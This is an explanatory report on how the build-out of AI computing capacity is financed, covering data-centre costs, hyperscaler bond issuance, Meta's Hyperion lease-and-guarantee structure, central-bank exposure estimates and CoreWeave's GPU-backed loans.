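# Credit conditions and the financing of AI computing capacity

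## Why larger training runs need borrowed money

Developers have to train a large AI model before they can sell it. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough to use. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, excluding compute used for experiments or for serving customers. More training compute has generally led to better models, so the companies that train the most capable ones (frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) keep increasing it. That requires more chips, more buildings to hold them and more electricity, and somebody has to pay for most of this before the new model exists.

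### How fast compute and its cost grow

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× (*Trends in AI* dashboard, 2026, last updated November 5). At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

Training costs have grown more slowly than the computation used, at 3.5× a year, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing the 5× yearly growth in computation by 1.49 gives roughly 3.4, which is close to the measured 3.5 even though the two trends cover different periods.

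Longer runs have also held down the money that developers need up front, because a set of chips that works for twice as long does twice the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. On these figures, the price of the chips behind the largest runs would have grown by only about 2.4× a year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.49), though this rough calculation ignores changes in how well developers use their chips. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If compute keeps growing at 5× a year after that, spending on chips would have to grow by about 3.4× a year, unless developers spread their runs over more of the data centres they already use.

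### What a gigawatt costs

Large AI data centres are measured by their electrical power, and the biggest are now around a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. About $30 billion of that is for IT hardware. The other $14 billion covers land, the building, construction labour, and the mechanical and electrical equipment for power and cooling.

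The gigawatt in that estimate is power that reaches the servers. Cooling and other overheads draw power too, so the cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, closer to $30 billion. Published estimates may differ partly because some use server power and others use total facility power.

Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, gave a similar estimate of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The company counted up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. That leaves about $15 billion for everything else, nearly the same split as Epoch AI's. In September 2025, Barclays analysts used a higher figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, with 65–70% of it for computing and networking, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's 'Jensen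 Math' Of $50 Billion Revenue Per GW* (2025). A working figure of $40–50 billion per gigawatt seems fair, with about two thirds of it for computing equipment.

Electricity costs much less than hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* estimates that a gigawatt-scale site uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Foxconn gives the same figure. Foxconn put yearly hardware depreciation at about six times that amount, or nearly $8 billion, which would write off $32 billion of racks in about four years.

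A training run costs far less than the data centre it needs. A developer that had the whole site to itself for six months, a tenth of the data centre's life, would use up perhaps $4.5 billion of hardware life and electricity. But the whole data centre has to be built before the run can start, so someone has to put up the full $47 billion and earn it back over years of later use by the same developer or others.

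### Who could pay for it out of income

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then under $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that rate, one gigawatt of computing capacity would have taken about five years of sales to buy. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic's had reached at least $47 billion by May. At its May rate, Anthropic could have bought one gigawatt with a year's sales, but only if it spent nothing on anything else.

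An item of November 18 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers experiments and service to customers as well as training, and it is growing about 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. A company in this position can commit to large payments over the coming years much more easily than it can pay the purchase price today.

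The hyperscalers (a loose name for the largest cloud and technology companies) have older businesses that bring in cash. Operating cash flow measures that cash. It is what a company collects from customers, minus what it pays to run the business, before it buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Spending on those assets is capital expenditure. Quartz (2026) reported that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. The 2025 total would pay for about nine gigawatts of capacity at Epoch AI's price, though not all of it was spent on AI.

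For a while the hyperscalers could fund the AI build-out from their own earnings, but they now also borrow. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed cited estimates of $500–600 billion for the initial investment since 2023, and thought that a significant portion had come from the companies' retained earnings. By then they were turning to public and private debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that borrowing paid for a rising share of spending as it outgrew the companies' usual investments. The Federal Reserve judged in November that strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to issue debt "until this year", in the wording of EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

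### Who pays whom, and when

A hyperscaler can borrow in its own name and build for itself, but a frontier developer usually relies on a longer chain of companies. Lenders (banks, insurers, investment funds) put money into a special purpose vehicle, or SPV, which is a company created for one deal to own the asset and owe the debt. The SPV pays a site developer, who contributes land, permits and a power connection and manages construction. Either the same SPV or a second one pays a chip supplier, since buildings and chips often have separate financing. A cloud company rents the finished capacity and supplies it to the AI developer. Money from the AI developer's customers then passes back through these companies to the lenders.

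| Who pays | Whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | SPV | In stages, as construction advances and chips arrive |
| SPV | Site developer and builders | During construction, starting about two years before a gigawatt site is complete |
| SPV | Chip supplier | As the racks arrive |
| Customers | AI developer | As they use the models, or by subscription |
| AI developer | Cloud company | From the handover of the capacity, over a contract of several years |
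| Cloud company | SPV | As rent, from the handover |
| SPV | Lenders | Interest and repayment, out of the rent |

Real deals drop or merge some of these links. In a financing deal that Epoch AI traced, for example, Anthropic leases its chips directly from the SPV that owns them, while a cloud company called Fluidstack rents the buildings.

The spending in the first three rows starts well before the income in the others. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the site then spends six to nine months on a training run, spending on the building will have started nearly three years before the new model has a paying customer. Chips arrive later, so the wait to earn back money spent on them is closer to one year. Capacity that serves an existing model starts to earn as soon as it opens, which is one reason lenders may prefer a site that can both train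 and serve models. Until the site earns rent, interest builds up on the debt, so the borrower has to raise enough to cover that too.

### The terms lenders use

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company gets cash now, pays interest, and repays the amount borrowed on a set date. Rating agencies grade how likely the company is to make these payments. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, which many insurers and pension funds can hold little of. The spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over government bonds of the same maturity, usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A company that pays 6% when the government pays 4.5% has a spread of 150 basis points.

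The spread measures how risky lenders consider a borrower, separately from the general level of interest rates, so one can rise without the other. In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, government bond yields had risen significantly since the previous edition, yet corporate spreads were still below their long-run median, according to a summary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). Credit default swaps, which are insurance against default, provide another measure of the same risk. The buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its debts, so a rising premium means investors have become more worried.

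When the borrower is an SPV, lenders look mainly at the project itself. The building or the chips serve as collateral, which the lenders can take and sell if payments stop. Many of these loans are private credit, which investment funds and insurers provide directly, outside banks and public bond markets. An AI developer with only two or three years of large revenue has little record for lenders to judge, so a stronger company may add a backstop, a promise to cover some of the payments or losses if the main payer defaults. The stronger company is often a supplier that gains from the sale. Its credit standing supports the loan, but it doesn't have to pay unless there is a default.

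### Dearer credit and no credit

Credit can tighten in two ways, which affect a project very differently. In the first, lenders charge more. One extra percentage point on a fully borrowed $44 billion adds $440 million a year in interest, which is a third of the electricity bill and about 5% of the roughly $9 billion that Foxconn's figures imply for depreciation and power. A project with thin margins may not survive that increase, but a developer that cannot get enough chips to meet demand would probably pay it.

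Suppose instead that lenders will not supply the last $10 billion at any interest rate. Economists call this credit rationing. It can be rational because a higher rate raises the payments the same rent has to cover, and past some point it makes default more likely without making the lender any better off. Without the loan, the project has to shrink, wait or find another backer, even if it would have made money. Rationing is much harder to measure than a rise in spreads, which is easy to see in market prices, because it mostly shows up as deals that get smaller or never close.

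### How much the industry has borrowed

The Federal Reserve took its first close look at debt in the data-centre build-out in its November report. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of investment-grade bond issuance by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Lichtenberg adds that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt, but the mix has widened beyond ordinary corporate bonds to include private debt, structured credit (securities backed by pools of loans or leases) and project finance.

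Other totals differ because they count different things. According to EconoTimes, the $680 billion includes public deals and privately sold securities that large institutions may resell to one another (under Rule 144A in American securities law), but excludes direct private placements. EconoTimes also reports an unattributed market estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt issuance in 2026, and an estimate of about $368 billion for investment-grade AI bonds alone. It puts the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $228–296 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure is a better reference point because its coverage is at least clear. None of these figures includes leases that have not started, guarantees or purchase contracts, which together total more than $3 trillion at seven large technology companies.

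Those figures all cover new debt. The Federal Reserve estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing was more than $1.1 trillion in October. Private credit adds an amount that nobody can measure well. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles among the holders of the riskier slices. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a broad set of borrowers, including technology giants, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and electric utilities.

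## Bonds and leases of the largest technology companies

Bonds that hyperscalers sell in their own names are the cheapest source of money for AI capacity after a company's earnings. Most of these companies have little debt for their size and are rated AA- or above, near the top of the investment-grade range.

### From cash flow to bonds

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company can build without outside money while its free cash flow is positive. In 2025, the investment that AI-focused companies needed outgrew their internal cash, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The report shows free cash flow declining at Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, with further declines forecast.

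The main cause is that spending plans keep growing. In December 2025, analysts expected these hyperscalers' capital expenditure to be less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, they expected more than $1 trillion. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its forecast for its 2026 capital expenditure from $125–145 billion to $130–145 billion. It spent $31.08 billion in that quarter, according to BTW Media. Both the forecast and the quarterly figure include principal payments on finance leases.

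Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would buy about four and a half gigawatts of finished capacity. The companies would have to cover the shortfall from savings, lenders or shareholders. Alphabet already raised just under $85 billion from share sales in the second quarter of 2026.

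Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks the companies can carry the extra debt. Since the end of 2024, their borrowing has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323 billion, so they have added only about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA. But EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is a large cost for a company whose chips last four to six years. The forecast recovery also depends on slower growth in capital expenditure, and another few steps up in training compute could easily prevent that slowdown. Invesco may also own some of these bonds.

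### How a bond sale works

A large, well-known company can sell billions of dollars of bonds in a day. It hires banks, which offer investors bonds with several maturities, such as 5, 10 and 30 years, and a starting spread for each. Funds and insurers reply with the amount they want and the lowest spread they would accept. The banks collect these replies in an order book. If investors ask for several times the amount on offer, the banks cut the spread until the less keen investors drop out, then fix the price and divide up the bonds.

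New bonds usually have to yield a little more than the company's existing ones, or investors would buy those instead. The difference is called the concession. If a company's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 70 basis points and it sells new ones at 80, the concession of 10 basis points costs it $10 million a year on a $10 billion sale, which hardly matters to a hyperscaler. It matters more to investors who own the older bonds, because those tend to fall in price until they yield about as much as the new ones. Investors who expect the company to sell more bonds every few months have a reason to wait or to ask for a larger concession.

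The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years. Long maturities suit buildings, where most of the money from AI debt has gone so far, according to the Bank of England. They are poorly suited to chips, because a company that borrows for 20 years to buy chips that last five will go through four sets before it repays the loan.

Brill put the average investment-grade spread at the end of November 2026 in the high 70s of basis points, which is low. Total yields were nevertheless near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, because government bond yields were high. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) puts government yields close to two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Hyperscalers' borrowing costs have therefore risen mainly because of government bond yields rather than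 the companies' own credit.

Brill's figures for bonds issued in 2026, up to late November, are:

| Company | In dollars | In other currencies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | none | none |

These add up to about $229 billion. The Bank of England forecasts more than $305 billion for the full year, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). December sales alone probably won't close the $76 billion gap. The two counts may cover different companies, since the Bank of England includes SpaceX among the hyperscalers when estimating their total commitments.

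The Bank of England's forecast equals about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance worldwide. The Federal Reserve's figure is much higher, at 31%, but it covers all borrowing tied to advanced computing, including by companies other than hyperscalers, as a share of a market that excludes banks and other financial companies.

### When a safe borrower runs short of buyers

Funds limit how much they lend to any one company, however safe it is. An American mutual fund that calls itself diversified may put no more than 5% of its assets into any one issuer, a limit that applies to three quarters of its portfolio. Many funds and insurers set tighter limits of their own, and often limit their holdings in each sector too.

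A $20 billion bond fund that can put at most 2% of its assets in one company's bonds can hold $400 million of them. At that limit, the fund can't buy more at any spread unless it sells some or grows. A higher spread can still attract new investors and persuade others to buy up to their own limits. Once that demand is used up, the company faces credit rationing even though investors expect it to repay.

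In its July report, the Bank of England found that five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt at the end of 2025, but for more than 15% of new issuance in 2026 up to early May. The report cites a Barclays projection that the hyperscalers will finance $240 billion of their 2026 investment with investment-grade bonds, compared with the $150–170 billion of senior debt that the six biggest American banks together typically issue in a year. JP Morgan expects technology to overtake banking as the largest sector in the dollar investment-grade market by the end of 2026. Funds can hold less of the new technology debt than of bank debt before reaching their limits on single issuers, because the technology debt comes largely from four companies, while bank debt comes from many.

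There is little evidence so far, though, that any of these companies has reached a ceiling. The Bank of England judged in July that the market had absorbed the bonds easily, and Brill saw no effect on the broader market in November. Funds that track a bond index can also hold more of a company's debt as it borrows more, because its weight in the index grows. Amazon and Alphabet's $71 billion of bonds in other currencies may reflect a search for buyers who can hold more of their debt, but lower interest rates abroad could explain the bonds equally well. Companies with weaker credit have had more difficulty, notably Oracle, whose spreads widened.

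### Hyperion: renting a data centre that someone else borrows for

A company that wants to limit its own debt can have a separate vehicle borrow the money and build the data centre, then rent it. Meta did this with Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that houses its largest AI training cluster. Meta (2025) set out the main terms in October 2025:

1. Meta started the project itself, then transferred land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture.
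2. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital contributed about $7 billion in cash and took 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20% and received a one-off payment of about $3 billion.
3. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt privately to the bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors.
4. The owners agreed to fund development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes, which comes to roughly $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.
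5. Meta manages construction. Once the campus is complete, it rents all of it under leases with a first term of four years and options to extend.
6. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to make up a shortfall in the campus's value, up to a cap.

Meta's announcement gives no size, coupon or maturity for the debt. *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal*, by Bloomberg Law (2025), put the debt at $26 billion shortly before the deal closed. An investor's notes on invest24, which draw on press reports, give more than $27 billion of debt, $2.5 billion of equity, an A+ rating and a spread of 225 basis points. The figures in the notes are less certain than Meta's own, but on either debt figure, lenders would have supplied around nine tenths of the money. A fall of about a tenth in the campus's value would then leave the debt larger than the asset,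 so the lenders depend heavily on Meta.

The spread of 225 basis points is high for debt rated only one step below Meta's AA-, and is about 150 basis points above the recent investment-grade average. On $27 billion, those extra 150 basis points cost about $400 million a year, which the rent has to cover. Some of the premium presumably compensates investors for an unusual structure and for bonds that are harder to resell. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet and can leave the lease after four years. Because the vehicle is a separate issuer, it may also help funds stay within their limits on holdings from a single issuer, though a careful fund would count its bonds as exposure to Meta.

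The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except IT hardware, it would cover about two gigawatts. Servers for that capacity would cost about another $60 billion, so the joint venture financed less than a third of the cost of a working site. Meta has since expanded the plan to five gigawatts and more than $50 billion, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

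### What the guarantee covers

A four-year lease would normally be poor security for a loan this large. Meta could leave long before the lenders were repaid, and few other tenants could use a campus of that size. The residual-value guarantee solves this problem and, according to Bloomberg Law, set off a bidding war among lenders.

Suppose the guarantee sets a value of $20 billion for the campus at the end of year eight (the number is invented). If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth $14 billion, Meta pays the $6 billion difference. If it is worth $22 billion, Meta pays nothing. The guarantee is capped at $28 billion, slightly more than the reported debt. So the lenders can expect money from Meta whether it stays and pays rent or leaves and covers any shortfall, provided the guarantee's conditions are met.

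The guarantee is most likely to cost Meta money at a bad time. Meta would probably leave because it needed less computing than expected, or because the buildings no longer suited the newest chips. Other possible tenants would often have the same problem, so the campus would be worth less. The Bank of England warns that frontier data centres can quickly become outdated if they cannot support the latest chips. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) links the short leases to hardware lives of four to six years, because companies don't want to commit to a building for much longer than they can predict what they will put in it.

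Meta used the same structure again in July 2026, when it announced a venture for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock owning 80%. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* lists the terms as $12.5 billion of debt, a four-year lease with four options to extend it to as much as 20 years, and guarantees of about $13 billion that decline over time. As in the earlier deal, the guarantee starts out slightly larger than the debt.

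### Why the debt stays off Meta's books

ASC 810, the American accounting standard on consolidation, requires a company to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the vehicle. Owning only 20% of the vehicle doesn't by itself exempt Meta. Meta bears some of the risk because it is the sole tenant and guarantees the campus's value. It presumably leaves the debt out on the grounds that it lacks the required power, but that is a matter of judgement because Meta also manages the construction and the property.

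Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting treatment but listed it as a key audit matter, according to *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for judgements that are especially difficult to check, so the listing is a reason to read the terms closely, but it does not mean EY found an error.

A separate standard, ASC 842, governs the lease. A tenant records a liability once the lease begins and counts an extension only if it is reasonably certain to extend. Meta can therefore record about four years of rent for buildings that should last for decades. It has to record the residual-value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. According to a filing quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Meta has judged that payments are "not probable" and has recorded no liability for the guarantee.

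Meta is not reasonably certain to stay beyond four years, and it doesn't expect to pay much if it leaves. Both judgements can be true if the campus holds its value. If the value fell, Meta would have a strong financial reason to stay and pay rent, which would make the short lease more like a long one.

### Shadow borrowing

The BIS calls arrangements like this "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work much like debt but are mostly kept off a company's balance sheet. In the common form it describes, a vehicle raises equity from several sponsors and debt from private lenders. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or promises to buy the vehicle's computing capacity, sometimes with a guarantee. The hyperscaler then pays over many years instead of making a large payment upfront. Hyperion differs mainly in its short first lease, which makes the guarantee more important.

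Private lenders have supplied much of this money. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going into AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Private credit gives a hyperscaler another group of lenders, who may be able to lend more when bond funds cannot. But the BIS points out that private lenders may lend less in a downturn, which could make it hard for a vehicle to refinance its debt. If the hyperscaler then has to pay out on a guarantee, it must find the cash when borrowing is already harder.

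Meta is an example of how quickly such commitments can build up. At the end of March 2026, it had signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). These leases start between then and 2036 and run for as long as 30 years. Meta also had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contracts, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centres. One quarter later, the leases had reached $279 billion and the contracts $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith and BTW Media.

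Under the contracts outstanding in March, Meta had to pay $42.25 billion during the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027. Most of the total is due after 2027, and Meta will have to pay it even if credit tightens. In that case, any cuts would have to come from projects that Meta has not yet committed to.

Some purchase commitments by the largest technology companies also help smaller companies borrow. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but owes less if the provider sells that capacity to other customers. The provider can show its lenders that the capacity will earn money even if no other customer wants it.

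### The $3 trillion and the $4 trillion

Two central banks have tried to add up these obligations. Their totals overlap heavily, but they cover different companies, and only one includes debt.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $3 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
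| Debt already issued | Excluded | Included |
| Other obligations | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts, residual-value guarantees | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities |

Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve's total consists of more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. The contracts are mostly "take-or-pay", which means the buyer owes the money even if it doesn't use what it ordered. The description of the Bank of England's total comes from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), and its list of companies comes from Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

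EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's figure had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the middle of 2026. Adding that debt would bring the figure to nearly $4 trillion, close to the Bank of England's total. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Bank of England leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom and includes SpaceX.

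Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's number from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases came to $1.14 trillion and purchase contracts to $1.93 trillion. Guarantees for other companies, counted at their maximum value, came to $115 billion, or about 4% of the total. Nvidia signed another guarantee in August, after the period covered, which would raise that share to about 7%. Cape Fear's method may differ from the Federal Reserve's, and its lease figure is somewhat higher than the one in the Federal Reserve's chart. Still, its figures suggest that most of the $3 trillion is for things the companies have ordered for themselves. Alphabet alone had $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, some of which may have little to do with AI.

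A company that rents a building loses money only to the extent that the building is worth less to it than the rent. Guarantees cost nothing unless someone defaults, leaves early or sells an asset for less than the promised value. The totals therefore measure how much the companies could have to pay under their contracts. A forecast of losses would also need the probability of each bad outcome and the value of what the companies received in return.

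The Federal Reserve's figure also includes future payments at face value. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth about $12.5 billion today. That is one reason the Federal Reserve warns against comparing its figure directly with debt.

Losses could still spread beyond the companies in either total. Data-centre developers, smaller cloud companies and AI developers have their own debts, and many of their lenders rely on a hyperscaler's lease or order. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, worries that complicated financing makes it hard to tell who would bear a loss, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). When investors can't tell, they may stop lending to sound projects along with weak ones. Barr is less worried about direct losses, partly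 because debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

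## Loans secured on chips and customer contracts

A neocloud is a company that rents out AI chips, usually without an older business to pay for them. CoreWeave, one of the best known, expects revenue of about $13 billion and capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). At the end of September it owed about $46.9 billion, and its bonds are high yield. Its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income.

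Even so, a CoreWeave subsidiary obtained an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026 with a rating of A3 from Moody's, three steps above the bottom of investment grade. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, calls it the first investment-grade financing backed by AI chips. The lenders rely mainly on one customer's promise to pay, and very little on CoreWeave itself.

### How a delayed-draw loan works

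In a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), lenders commit a fixed sum at the start. The borrower takes the money in stages and repays it over a set term. CoreWeave numbers its loans of this kind, and the one from March is DDTL 4.0. Its main terms come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, and from the first-quarter accounts of CoreWeave (2026):

1. A customer signs a contract to rent computing capacity. CoreWeave does not name this one, but Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by a venture capital firm, describes it as a hyperscaler.
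2. An SPV buys the servers for that contract. The lenders get a claim on nearly everything the SPV owns, and on its shares.
3. The SPV draws the loan as it buys equipment, until June 2027. Meanwhile it pays 0.5% a year on the part it has not drawn.
4. The customer's payments go into the SPV's own account. Loan payments come out of that account before CoreWeave can take what is left.
5. Monthly repayments start by mid-2027, and the loan ends in March 2032.

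About $4.5 billion of the loan has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. The other $4 billion or so has a fixed rate, 2 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds. Including fees, the loan cost about 7% a year at the end of March. Lenders will finance up to 90% of the cost of the equipment, so the full $8.5 billion could help buy about $9.4 billion of equipment. At the prices Epoch AI gives, that is enough for the IT hardware in roughly 300 megawatts of capacity.

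Debt-service coverage is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. Once the drawing period ends, DDTL 4.0 requires a ratio of at least 1.15. An SPV with $100 million in payments due must have at least $115 million available, and that $115 million could fall by 13% before it fell short. The SPV must also hold enough in reserve to cover about three months of debt payments and operating costs.

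If a data centre misses its delivery date, loan repayments can start early, just when the site is earning less than planned.

### Why the customer matters most

CoreWeave has since borrowed for customers with weaker credit and for shorter contracts. The rates were much higher:

| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.0 | DDTL 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
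| Floating rate | SOFR + 2.25% | SOFR + 4.50% | SOFR + 5.50% |
| Moody's rating | A3 | Ba2 | Ba2 |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | After about five years |
| Minimum coverage | 1.15 | 1.35 | Not announced |
| Customers | One hyperscaler | Two large companies below investment grade | A mixed group, on contracts averaging three years |
| CoreWeave's guarantee | Only for specified misconduct | Full | Yes |

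CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (May 2026) gives the terms of DDTL 5.0, and CoreWeave described the customers when it announced the loan. CoreWeave says an earlier $2.6 billion loan, DDTL 3.0, paid for capacity for OpenAI. That loan runs until August 2030 and had an effective rate of 9% in March.

Wing concludes from the 3.25-point gap that lenders are mostly pricing the customer's credit and the length of the contract, since the borrower and the chips are the same. That seems broadly right, although the loans also differ in their guarantees and in when CoreWeave sold them. DDTL 2.0 allows a cleaner comparison because it has investment-grade and riskier loans in the same agreement. According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), lenders finance 90% of the equipment on the investment-grade loans but only 60% on the others. The riskier loans cost 13 points over SOFR. CoreWeave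 also has to find an extra $300 million elsewhere for each $1 billion of servers it finances with them.

A contract with a good customer does little to protect lenders if the customer can leave early. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* gives the example of a ten-year contract that the customer can cancel after 90 days. Lenders therefore check when the customer may terminate, what it would then owe, and whether it can pay less if capacity arrives late. The law firm BCLP says in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that lenders also need clear rights over the revenue account and the main contracts. Without those rights, a lender might seize the servers but lose the customer.

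Under CoreWeave's loan agreements, certain adverse events in an important customer contract count as a default on the loan. Under DDTL 2.1, if CoreWeave and a customer agree to shorten or reprice a contract the loan covers, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to lower it. Other funds must then replace the lost contract revenue, and CoreWeave guarantees the loan.

### What used chips are worth

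Most of CoreWeave's earlier contract-backed loans were safer than DDTL 5.5 in one respect, because the contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. DDTL 5.5 runs for about five years against contracts that average three (CoreWeave, 2026), so its lenders are relying on customers to renew or on somebody else to rent the chips. They charged one percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0, presumably in part because of this risk.

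There is little evidence on how good a bet these loans are. The Chicago Booth article says that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. CoreWeave cites strong demand for the loan as a sign that lenders trust the chips' long-term value, but it has an interest in that reading, and chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes chip production as the main limit on computing growth in early 2026. Old chips are easy to rent out when customers can't get new ones, but a loan that ends in 2031 depends on the chips staying rentable after the shortage ends.

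The same uncertainty is behind the dispute over depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. CoreWeave's first-quarter charge of $1.1 billion implies an average life of about six years for its equipment and building improvements together. Foxconn's figures for a gigawatt site imply about four years for servers. A shorter life raises the annual charge and lowers profit. If CoreWeave had spread the cost of its technology equipment over four years instead of six, its costs for the quarter would have been about $500 million higher. It reported a net loss of $740 million for the quarter.

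An old chip may well keep earning money on less demanding work after developers stop using it to train their largest models, as those who favour the longer schedule argue. But it can still lose most of its resale price during that time, and a lender cannot work out from a six-year schedule what the chips would sell for in year three.

Depreciation can change how much a company may borrow, even though it does not change how much cash comes in. One test in DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 keeps the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost. After three years, chips that cost $1 billion count as $500 million on a six-year schedule and $250 million on a four-year one. The slower schedule lets the borrower keep a larger loan, regardless of what the chips would sell for.

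### When the loan exceeds the value of the chips

Suppose an SPV buys $1 billion of servers with a loan for 90% of the cost, and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. Assume that the servers lose 30% of their remaining market value each year. This rate is only an illustration, since reliable resale prices are lacking. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

| End of year | Loan balance | Market value | Shortfall | Balance if the loan had covered 70% |
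|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | none | 700 |
| 1 | 720 | 700 | 20 | 560 |
| 2 | 540 | 490 | 50 | 420 |
| 3 | 360 | 343 | 17 | 280 |
| 4 | 180 | 240 | none | 140 |
| 5 | 0 | 168 | none | 0 |

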